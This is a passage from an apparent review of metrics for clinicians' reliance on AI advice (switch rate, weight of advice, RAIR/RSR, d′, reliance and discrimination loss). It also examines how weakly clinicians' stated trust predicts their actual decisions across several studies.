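A and B initially agree with the AI in 70 percent of cases and switch to its answer in 47 percent of the rest, so their final agreement rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.47 = 0.84. A clinician who ignored the AI would still agree with it in 70 percent of cases. The switch rate avoids this problem by leaving out the initial agreements, but it is undefined for a clinician who never initially disagrees with the AI and unreliable for one who does so only twice.

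### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a risk or a dose, a clinician can move part of the way toward the advice. The weight of advice is the share of the distance covered:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 30 percent, the weight given to the advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it.

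The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, even a small change in the answer can produce a large weight. A doctor who starts at 20 percent, sees 21 and settles on 25 has a weight of 5, and a few such cases can dominate an average. A doctor who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Some versions of the formula use absolute distances, which remove the minus sign, so moving from 20 to 10 after seeing 60 would also give 0.25. The appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis also prints the fraction upside down, so the doctor who moved a quarter of the way would score 4.

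Weight of advice, like the switch rate, doesn't account for whether the advice was correct. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, every switch has a weight of 1 and every refusal a weight of 0, so the average over the 30 disagreements is 0.47 for both A and B. A researcher who knows the correct answers can distinguish A from B by averaging the weights separately for correct and incorrect advice. A's average is 0.60 when the AI is right and 0.20 when it is wrong, while B's averages are 0.30 and 0.80.

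### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this separation into a pair of scores that many experiments now report.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the right answer / cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

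Clinician A has a RAIR of 12/20 = 0.60 and an RSR of 8/10 = 0.80. Clinician B has a RAIR of 6/20 = 0.30 and an RSR of 2/10 = 0.20. The scores distinguish the two clinicians and show that B does worse with both correct and incorrect advice.

Both scores leave out the 70 initial agreements, which cannot show whether a clinician relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

RAIR and RSR should be read together, because a clinician who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and one who always follows the advice has the reverse. In the experiment that introduced the scores, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. Without explanations of the advice, RAIR was 29.6 percent and RSR was 71.9 percent. People therefore switched to wrong advice in 28.1 percent of cases, about as often as they switched to right advice.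 The paper interprets the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but they were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong, and this protected them when the AI was wrong.

When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9 percent and RSR stayed about the same, at 69.5 percent. The gap between the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice therefore grew from about 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. This is modest evidence that the highlighting helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

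RAIR is undefined if the AI is never right when the person's first answer is wrong, and RSR is undefined if the person's first answer is never right when the AI is wrong. The more accurate the AI, the fewer cases there are for calculating RSR. The invented example has 10 such cases out of 100, and an AI that was right 95 percent of the time would leave at most five. Schemmer and colleagues got more cases by choosing reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, although their AI was right on 86 percent of reviews overall. This makes the RSR estimate more stable, but participants see far more errors than users of the real system would, which may make them warier.

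### Discrimination and threshold

A person can accept more right advice in two ways, by getting better at recognizing it or by accepting more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, has a separate number for each. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice-taking. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas are:

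d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. The threshold, c, is positive for someone reluctant to accept advice and negative for someone who accepts it readily. The formulas assume that the person's impressions of right and wrong advice follow two bell curves of equal width.

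If only the disagreements count, H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR. The table adds a third clinician, C, who gives the same first answers but switches in 16 of the 20 disagreements when the AI is right and in 4 of the 10 when it is wrong.

| | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 80 |
| Clinician B | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.37 | −0.16 | 68 |
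| Clinician C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 82 |

B's negative d′ means that B accepted wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice. A and C distinguish right from wrong advice equally well, but C gets two more cases right by accepting advice more readily. This helps because the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. With a worse AI, accepting advice as readily as C does would cause more errors than it prevented.

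Real interventions can work in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without plain-language explanations and found that the explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they made people more willing to follow the AI by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at spotting errors.

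Berger and colleagues reanalyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical, and found poor discrimination and a high threshold. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and kept their own 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a threshold of roughly 0.6. The researchers then simulated having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. This person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right but rejected it only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong, which corresponds to roughly the same d′ and a threshold of about −0.3. The procedure was still more accurate in all ten datasets because the AI was right in most disagreements.

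A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite or undefined, because z has no finite value there. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, used this correction whenever a rate reached 0 or 1. In small samples, the correction can produce a nonzero d′ for a clinician who treated right and wrong advice exactly alike. For example, if the advice was right in 20 disagreements and wrong in 10, and the clinician rejected it every time, the corrected hit and false-alarm rates would be 0.5/21 and 0.5/11, giving a d′ of −0.29.

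Readers also need to check what a study counts as a hit. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. A hit meant finding a theme that was there, whether or not the AI had recommended that answer. People who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people who worked alone, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In a sepsis study, the corresponding threshold would be how much evidence doctors need to diagnose sepsis. An AI that raised many alarms might lower that threshold, and it could not be compared with a threshold for accepting the AI's advice.

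### One-step and two-step designs

The clinicians in the invented example used a two-step design, answering before they saw the advice. In a one-step design, the advice appears with the case, and researchers record only the final answer. The switch rate, weight of advice, RAIR and RSR all require a first answer, so researchers can compute them only from a two-step design or by using a substitute for the missing first answer.

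With a one-step design, researchers can still compare the final answers with the advice and the truth. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) showed in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, for a given AI accuracy, each agreement rate allows a range of final accuracy. If the AI is right in 80 percent of cases and the agreement rate is 84 percent, final accuracy could be anywhere from 64 to 96 percent. Someone who accepted 84 percent of the advice at random would be right in about 70 percent of cases. A's final accuracy of 80 percent is above that figure and B's 68 percent is just below it, so a one-step study would also have found that A used the advice better.

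For yes-or-no questions, AI accuracy, agreement rate and final accuracy together determine how often a person accepted and rejected right and wrong advice. Person A accepted right advice 72 times and wrong advice 12 times, and rejected each 8 times. But in 60 of the 72 cases where A accepted right advice, A had already reached the same answer alone. In a one-step study, these cases would look the same as the 12 in which the AI changed A's mind.

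The same problem affects d′. A clinician who ignored the AI would match it in 60 of the 80 cases where it was right and 10 of the 20 where it was wrong. Over all 100 cases, that gives a d′ of 0.67, which reflects only the clinician's own skill at diagnosing sepsis but could be mistaken for a fair ability to judge advice.

Two-step designs also have drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people don't give a separate answer before seeing the AI's, and that people who have given a first answer may cling to it. Researchers can instead estimate what people would have answered alone. Schoeffer and colleagues describe work by Tejeda and colleagues, who used a statistical model of how people use advice to infer their reliance without asking for a first answer. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the model.

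Some researchers have recommended the two-step design to reduce overreliance because they expect people who have already thought about a case to notice when the advice is wrong. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier evidence in its favor. Veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to answer first, and in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a two-step design reduced overreliance more than a one-step design with explanations.

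Spillner and colleagues compared the designs directly. They asked 298 people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Of these, 152 saw the AI's prediction at once and 146 answered before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation that listed the three most relevant facts about the student. The AI was simulated and got 4 of the 15 students wrong, making it about as accurate as the people in a pilot of the task.

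Spillner and colleagues found no evidence that the two-step design reduces overreliance. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction accepted significantly more wrong predictions than those who didn't, with or without explanations. Based on the reported effect, their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. The researchers suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterward.

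The result comes from only four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. The researchers picked the errors at random, so participants could not learn where the AI tended to fail. Doctors who know where a system tends to fail might behave differently. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a two-step experiment measures what would happen on a ward where the advice appears immediately. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow where it will be used.

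### Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss

RAIR and RSR weight every mistake equally, and they don't show how much better the person could have done with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both the person's and the AI's recommendations, and must choose one of the two.

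Their method uses four scores. The baseline is what the ideal decision-maker would score by always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better. In the invented example, always following the AI is better and gives 80 right answers. The benchmark is the best possible score when choosing case by case. If the patient's data always showed who was right, the benchmark would be 90, since both the clinician and the AI are wrong in the other 10 cases.

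The next score is the best that the ideal decision-maker could achieve at the clinician's own switch rate. A and B both switched 14 times. Had all 14 switches been to right answers, they would have had 60 + 14 + 10 = 84 cases right. The last score is what the clinician actually achieved, 80 for A and 68 for B. Guo and colleagues then define two losses:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's switch rate) / (benchmark − baseline)

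Discrimination loss = (best score at the person's switch rate − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Both clinicians have a reliance loss of (90 − 84) / (90 − 80) = 0.6, because each switched in 14 disagreements instead of the ideal 20. A's discrimination loss is (84 − 80) / 10 = 0.4, and B's is (84 − 68) / 10 = 1.6. B's main problem is switching in the wrong cases, and telling B to use the AI more would do little to fix that.

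Guo and colleagues also define underreliance unusually, as an overall switch rate below the ideal one. By that definition, B underrelies even though B accepted 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations that contradicted a right answer. By the more common definition, each of those 8 decisions is overreliance.

Because the framework uses payoffs, researchers can weight some errors more heavily than others. A missed case of sepsis could count for more than an unnecessary antibiotic, and a clinician who accepted too many false alarms would then lose less than one who dismissed true alarms.

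The benchmark is hard to estimate. If nothing in the patients' data helped show when the AI was wrong, the ideal decision-maker would follow it in all 30 disagreements and get 80 right. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and both losses would be undefined. In practice, the benchmark usually lies between the two extremes. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating every outcome in the data as if it were predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and choosing the best policy for each group.

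Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments, none of them medical. In one, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led them to rely on it too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. General warnings about the AI's accuracy would probably not have helped much, but showing people which questions it tended to get wrong might have.

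In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal combination of the two barely beat the AI alone. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI could do better together.

The remaining experiment compared one-step and two-step designs in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Reliance loss was lower in the two-step design, but discrimination loss was slightly higher. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them recognize the AI's mistakes. Together with the result from Spillner and colleagues, this suggests that the effect of answering first depends on the task.

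The method allows only a choice between the human's answer and the AI's, so it does not fit a doctor who settles on a dose between the two. Discrimination loss also does not separate a person's errors in judging when the AI is likely to be right from their errors in judging when they are likely to be right themselves.

### Which scores researchers report

Raees and Papangelis found no standard way of scoring reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed in 2026. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a measure of overreliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. Eight reported agreement rates, eight switch rates and eight a measure of underreliance. Five reported accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. On that measure, clinician A would score 67 percent and clinician B 27 percent. Only one experiment used weight of advice. Newer work often reports several scores. *More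 Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, reports RAIR, RSR and accuracy after initial disagreement for people who received advice from several AI systems.

The same term can also refer to different calculations. Researchers currently use at least three denominators to calculate overreliance, and these give very different results for clinicians A and B.

| What counts as overreliance | Clinician A | Clinician B |
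|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of all initial disagreements (the formula in Raees and Papangelis) | 2/30 = 7% | 8/30 = 27% |
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong (1 − RSR) | 2/10 = 20% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Final answers that match wrong advice, as a share of all wrong advice (Spillner and colleagues) | 12/20 = 60% | 18/20 = 90% |

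A reader who compared A's 7 percent in one paper with 60 percent in another might conclude that the second group of clinicians was far more gullible, even though both groups behaved identically. If a paper reports the underlying counts, readers can calculate whichever version they need. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this somewhat easier by defining each of the four possible outcomes of a disagreement before combining them. Formulas copied from reviews also need checking. The RSR formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis has the same numerator and denominator, so it would always give 1.

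Much of the difference in the table comes from the 10 cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of treating these cases. Ten of the experiments used the "traditional" view, which counts them as overreliance because it is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another 10 used the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves them out. Two used the "dominance" view, which puts them in a separate category called detrimental reliance. These cases matter to a hospital because an AI that confirms a doctor's mistake may stop the doctor from ordering the test that would have revealed it, and RAIR and RSR cannot measure that harm.

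All of these scores also require someone to decide whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis note that this is often difficult with generative AI, because there may be no single correct answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures of reliance on it. If a language model suggests four tests, two of them useful, and the doctor orders one useful test and one useless one, RAIR and RSR have no obvious value until reviewers judge each suggestion separately.

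## Does stated trust predict clinicians' decisions?

Few studies have measured trust and reliance in the same clinicians. In those that have, clinicians who report more trust in a system usually give its advice somewhat more weight, but the link tends to be weak. The best evidence also suggests that more trusting clinicians accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. A hospital could use trust scores to roughly estimate how much advice its doctors will accept, but it would learn little about whether they will notice when the advice is wrong.

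### Trust among 223 dermatologists

The most direct test comes from Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through an email to members of the German professional association. The participants averaged 15 years of experience in the field. Each one rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw the AI's rating beside their own and could move the slider again.

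The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions. They told participants it was 80 percent accurate, but not which ratings were wrong. Participants also rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale, using statements such as "I believe in the system".

The AI's advice barely changed the dermatologists' accuracy. By the paper's counts, they classified 63.9 percent of the lesions correctly on their own and 64.9 percent with the AI. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in 139 of these, a RAIR of 10 percent. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and they kept the right answer in 487 of these, an RSR of 86 percent.

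The dermatologists were cautious about all advice, so those figures don't show healthy caution. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 14 percent of cases and a wrong answer after right advice in only 10 percent. These rates correspond to a d′ of about −0.2 and a threshold of about 1.2, which means the dermatologists were very reluctant to accept advice and showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad.

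Küper and colleagues judge the dermatologists' ability to tell right advice from wrong more favorably based on the weight of advice, which was significantly higher for right advice. The difference was very small, however, and both averages round to 0.1. The scoring rule may also have made the dermatologists' discrimination look worse than it was, because it counted any final position from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion. Leaving a right answer could therefore take less movement than reaching one. If a lesion is malignant, for example, a dermatologist who starts at 62, sees the AI at 20 and moves to 58 counts as misled after moving only 4 points. Another who starts at 20, sees the AI at 80 and moves halfway, to 50, still counts as wrong despite giving the advice a weight of 0.5.

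Dermatologists who reported more trust gave the advice more weight, but they were no better at choosing which advice to accept. Trust explained 5.8 percent of the variance in weight of advice, a correlation of 0.24. The paper's regression coefficients, which appear to be in raw units, imply that each extra point on the trust scale was associated with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and an RSR about 7 points lower. Better judgment of the advice could have raised RAIR without lowering RSR. At the overall averages, an extra point of trust would lower the threshold for accepting advice from about 1.2 to 0.9 and leave d′ near −0.2.

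The paper overstates the size of these effects. It reports that trust explained 24.1 percent of the variance in RAIR and 21 percent of the variance in RSR, and its discussion repeats the higher figure. The F statistics in the same paragraph give much smaller values. For a regression with one predictor:

R² = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

| Outcome | F (222 residual degrees of freedom) | R² | R | Variance explained, as printed |
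|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 13.6 | 0.058 | 0.24 | 5.8% |
| RAIR | 13.9 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 24.1% |
| RSR | 10.2 | 0.044 | 0.21 | 21% |

The last two printed percentages match R, the correlation, rather than R², the share of variance explained. Trust therefore explained about 6 percent of the variance in RAIR, not the printed 24 percent, and about 4 percent in RSR.

The other questionnaires did no better at identifying dermatologists who used the advice well. Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general trusted this system more, and through that trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. More experienced dermatologists trusted it less and had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, although experience did not correlate with accuracy. Enjoyment of technology, a sense of control over it and a liking for demanding thought were not significantly related to trust or reliance.

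### Lower trust in wrong advice, half of it accepted

Choudhury and colleagues also compared trust in right and wrong recommendations. Their 68 nurses and physicians rated their trust for each of 21 fictional patients, and the AI's recommendation was wrong for 11 of these patients. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than the right ones, after adjustment for factors such as the perceived difficulty of the case. They gave these ratings before learning whether the AI was right, so something about the wrong recommendations must have seemed less convincing.

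Participants nevertheless accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and refused 112 of the 680 right ones. With a hit rate of 568/680 = 0.835 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5, the formulas give:

d′ = z(0.835) − z(0.5) = 0.98 − 0 = 0.98

c = −½ × (0.98 + 0) = −0.49

These clinicians could tell right advice from wrong to some degree, and they accepted advice readily. The count of refusals includes 26 right recommendations with no recorded decision, because one of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit. Without the unrecorded decisions, d′ is 1.08 and c is −0.58.

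Choudhury and colleagues used a one-step design, so the nurses' d′ partly reflects their own diagnostic skill, while the dermatologists' d′ covers only initial disagreements with the AI. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that nurses judge advice better than dermatologists.

The average ratings and acceptance rates don't establish that clinicians sensed advice was wrong and followed it anyway. The same averages could arise if every participant accepted exactly the recommendations they trusted, whether right or wrong. Acceptance was 33.5 percentage points lower for wrong advice, so if people rated the advice they accepted 2.3 points above the advice they refused, the average rating would be 0.335 × 2.3 = 0.77 points lower for wrong advice, just as observed. Choudhury and colleagues caution that their results do not show that individuals recognized errors before accepting them. They did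 not test whether a person's rating of a recommendation predicted that person's decision about it.

The decisions may even have tracked correctness better than the ratings did. The 0.77-point gap in trust is about 0.4 standard deviations of the trust scores, while the decisions differed by 0.98 between right and wrong advice, in roughly comparable units. The comparison is rough because the statistical adjustment may have removed part of the gap in trust.

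The researchers would probably have found a link if they had tested for one within individuals, because the trust score included the likelihood of acting on a recommendation and participants gave their ratings just after accepting or refusing it.

The experiment also differed from ordinary clinical work. The AI was right only 48 percent of the time, so a participant who rejected every recommendation would have made more correct decisions than one who accepted every one. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost ten points, yet they accepted 66 percent of its recommendations. The first four recommendations were correct, which may have encouraged them. When the first wrong one appeared, average trust was about 3.5 in both sets of cases, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Most participants were nurses, who do not ordinarily make all of these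 diagnoses on their own. The researchers also relied on members of an online panel to state their profession truthfully.

### Hospital doctors with no clear link and with a strong one

Two 2023 studies of hospital doctors came to nearly opposite results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors the records of patients with sepsis and asked them to choose each patient's doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases the doctors also saw doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a research system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. In others they saw the suggested doses and, as an explanation, the five measurements that had contributed most to the AI's classification of the patient.

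Before starting, the doctors answered four questions about their enthusiasm for AI, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The behavioral measure was the distance between the dose a doctor chose and the dose the AI suggested. Enthusiasm correlated with that distance at −0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for the vasopressor. More enthusiastic doctors chose doses slightly closer to the AI's, but neither correlation was statistically significant, and enthusiasm accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance in distance for either treatment.

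After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were. Those ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained suggestions, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations. The lack of correlation may also be because the explanations had almost no influence of their own. Compared with doctors who saw no suggestion, those who saw the AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 milliliters an hour without an explanation and 85 with one.

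The stronger link between stated trust and clinicians' decisions comes from a study in Vienna. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians to review the paper charts of 59 critically ill patients within four hours. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then gave a final one. The median weight of advice was 0.33. Afterward, the physicians rated their overall trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10.

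The paper contrasts low trust with fairly high reliance, but the two numbers have no common scale. A person who rates their trust at 4 out of 10 might normally move a third of the way toward an adviser. Comparing the physicians with one another is more informative, and shows that they had a good idea of how much they had relied on the computer. Those who reported more trust had given the advice more weight, with a correlation of 0.56, and those who said that the software had influenced them more had moved further toward it, with a correlation of 0.81.

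However, the physicians answered after the task. A physician who recalled revising most of her estimates may have inferred from this that she trusted the software. In that case, the correlation could arise even if trust had no effect on the physicians' decisions. The correlation of 0.56 is also imprecise because it comes from only 32 physicians. Its approximate 95 percent confidence interval is 0.26 to 0.76.

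Neither study measured appropriate reliance. Doctors have no agreed correct dose of fluid for a patient with sepsis, and the Vienna team did not compare the survival estimates with what happened to the patients. Stated trust correlated with weight of advice at 0.56, but the more trusting physicians may also have been misled more often.

### Changes that affect one measure and not the other

If trust determines reliance, a design that makes clinicians trust a system more should also make them rely on it more. The Vienna experiment can be used to test this. Laxar and colleagues told physicians that they were using two AI systems, one of which explained its estimates. Both actually showed the same estimates, and the explanation was a chart of influential factors, some fictional, with randomly generated values.

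Months after the sessions, the physicians who still remembered the systems gave a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 to the one with an explanation and 4 to the one without. The median weight of advice had been 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanation apparently made the system more trusted in retrospect without making its advice more influential. Memory may have distorted these late ratings, so they are weaker evidence than ratings collected on the day. Still, the study shows that trust and reliance can be correlated across people even when a design change has no visible effect on reliance. Physicians who trusted the software more relied on it more, but they did not rely more on the version they recalled trusting more.

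Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found a similar split between clinicians' ratings and decisions with a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. They had 24 intensive care clinicians in the United States each choose treatments for four patients from past records while thinking aloud. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with a chart of the most influential measurements than when it came as plain text. But they chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42 percent of cases with every version, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen its recommendation. With only 24 decisions for each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The researchers also picked cases where the AI departed from usual practice, which probably kept agreement low.

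Each recommendation covered both fluid and a vasopressor. The recordings showed that half of the clinicians took some parts of it and left others, which the paper calls negotiation, so full agreement described their behavior poorly. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, these 12 clinicians agreed with it on one treatment but not the other. Some changed the dose. One accepted the suggested vasopressor in principle but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Of the other 12 clinicians, seven ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected its advice as a whole, and two followed at least part of it every time.

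The clinicians who negotiated rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 on average, against 2.8 for everyone else. Usefulness ratings therefore corresponded to a difference in behavior, but many of the negotiators' decisions would have been recorded as refusals in a log that tracked only full acceptance. Some of the apparent gap between attitudes and behavior in other studies may also come from recording behavior only as yes or no. Even a detailed record of treatments can miss the AI's influence. One clinician who always kept to their own plan said a recommendation had "made me question more than I would've".

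Decisions can also improve while self-reports stay the same. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for physicians from an experiment in which 272 participants saw one of five kinds of information about an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed in similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Participants who made better decisions did not report a better understanding of the system. Understanding is a different attitude from trust, but a hospital that chose a display by asking staff which one helped them understand the AI could have rejected the one that improved decisions.

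Errors seem to lower people's stated trust in a system more than they reduce reliance on it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies, most of them outside medicine, in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk lowered stated trust in AI more than it lowered reliance. If clinicians respond the same way, a drop in their survey scores after a publicized failure would be poor evidence that they had started checking the system's advice.

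Stated and behavioral measures can also agree. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

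That agreement is between averages, and neither average changed. It does not show that the physicians who rated the advice more highly were the ones who adopted it, or that a label that lowered ratings would also have lowered adoption. Equal adoption of AI and human advice is desirable only if the two are equally good.

### Explanations for the weak link

The table lists the correlations from the studies that related individual clinicians' reports to their decisions. It leaves out Choudhury and colleagues' study because they did not test that relation.

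| Study | What clinicians reported | What they did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Trust in the system used | Weight of advice | 0.24 |
| Küper and colleagues | Trust in the system used | Kept right answers against wrong advice (RSR) | −0.21 |
| Nagendran and colleagues | General enthusiasm for AI | Distance from the AI's dose | −0.08 (fluid), −0.07 (vasopressor) |
| Laxar and colleagues | Trust in the software used | Weight of advice | 0.56 |
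| Laxar and colleagues | How far the software had influenced them | Weight of advice | 0.81 |

The correlations probably differ partly because some questions were much closer to the behavior than others. A doctor may be enthusiastic about AI in medicine and still think a particular dose is too high. The weakest correlations in the table come from a general attitude, and the strongest from a question about the same behavior the researchers recorded. Kopka and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public, whose trust in one piece of advice predicted switching better than their general propensity to trust technology did.

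Two further results fit this explanation. In the vignette study, participants' initial trust in AI had no clear association with their trust in the individual recommendations. Each extra point of initial trust was associated with only 0.07 points more trust in the recommendations (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.26). Among the dermatologists, a general propensity to trust technology was related to reliance only through trust in the specific system. But specific questions don't always predict reliance strongly, since the dermatologists' trust in the system they had used correlated with its influence at only 0.24. The specific questions also tended to come after the task, so memory of the decisions may account for part of their advantage.

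Another reason is that many experiments measure each person's behavior with very few decisions. Küper and colleagues collected 5,352 classifications, but only 569 could count toward RSR, an average of 2.6 per dermatologist. Someone with 2 relevant cases can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose dermatologists' true RSR varied with a standard deviation of 0.15. Chance would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.20, so only a little over a third of the variance in observed scores would reflect real differences between people. A true correlation of −0.35 with trust would then appear as about −0.21, the value in the table. The Vienna physicians each had up to 59 usable decisions, which may be one reason their correlation was higher.

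A correlation also shrinks when people have similar scores on one of the measures. If trust and reliance correlate at 0.5 among all doctors, and a study recruits doctors whose trust scores vary only half as much, the expected correlation falls to about 0.28. The trust ratings in these studies do not seem unusually narrow in range. On the seven-point scale in the vignette study, 18 percent of ratings were 2 or below and 27 percent were 6 or above.

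The dermatologists behaved much more uniformly. They made only 139 switches to a right answer, so at least 84 of the 223 made none. All of those dermatologists were at the bottom of the RAIR scale, whether they were mildly skeptical of the AI or would never have listened to it. This narrow range of behavior could have hidden part of its relation with trust. More persuasive advice or harder lesions might have separated the two groups.

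Reliance also varies from case to case, which one trust score per person cannot capture. A participant in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said of one patient, "I am ambivalent about this one", and let the AI decide. The same clinician dismissed its vasopressor dose for another patient with "Yeah, I don't think so." This variation should weaken correlations between trust and reliance most when researchers analyze single decisions, as Nagendran and colleagues seem to have done, and less when they average each person's decisions over the same set of patients, as in Vienna.

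Some of this variation is related to the difficulty of the case. Participants in the vignette study trusted recommendations about half a point less when they found the diagnosis harder. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust between right and wrong advice was also smaller in these cases, which suggests that errors were harder to recognize.

Küper and colleagues tested whether trust matters mainly when doctors are unsure of their own answer. They treated slider positions near either end as a sign of confidence. Confident dermatologists gave the advice less weight, but the relation between trust and reliance was no stronger among the unsure, and adding the interaction between trust and confidence explained no further variance. The slider is a crude measure of confidence, because a dermatologist may be certain that a lesion is ambiguous, so the idea is worth testing again by asking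 dermatologists directly how confident they are.

### What a null result can rule out

Nagendran and colleagues write that there was "no correlation" between doctors' attitudes and their decisions with the AI, which is a stronger claim than their results support. A p value above 0.05 means that a correlation of the observed size would not be very surprising if the true correlation were zero, but it might be equally unsurprising if the true correlation were 0.1 or 0.2.

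The reported p values of 0.075 and 0.092 fit a sample of about 520, or roughly six decisions with AI advice from each of the 86 doctors. If those decisions were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fluid correlation would run from −0.16 to 0.01. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, so the real interval is probably wider. A cautious calculation that uses a sample size of 86, the number of doctors, gives about −0.29 to 0.14.

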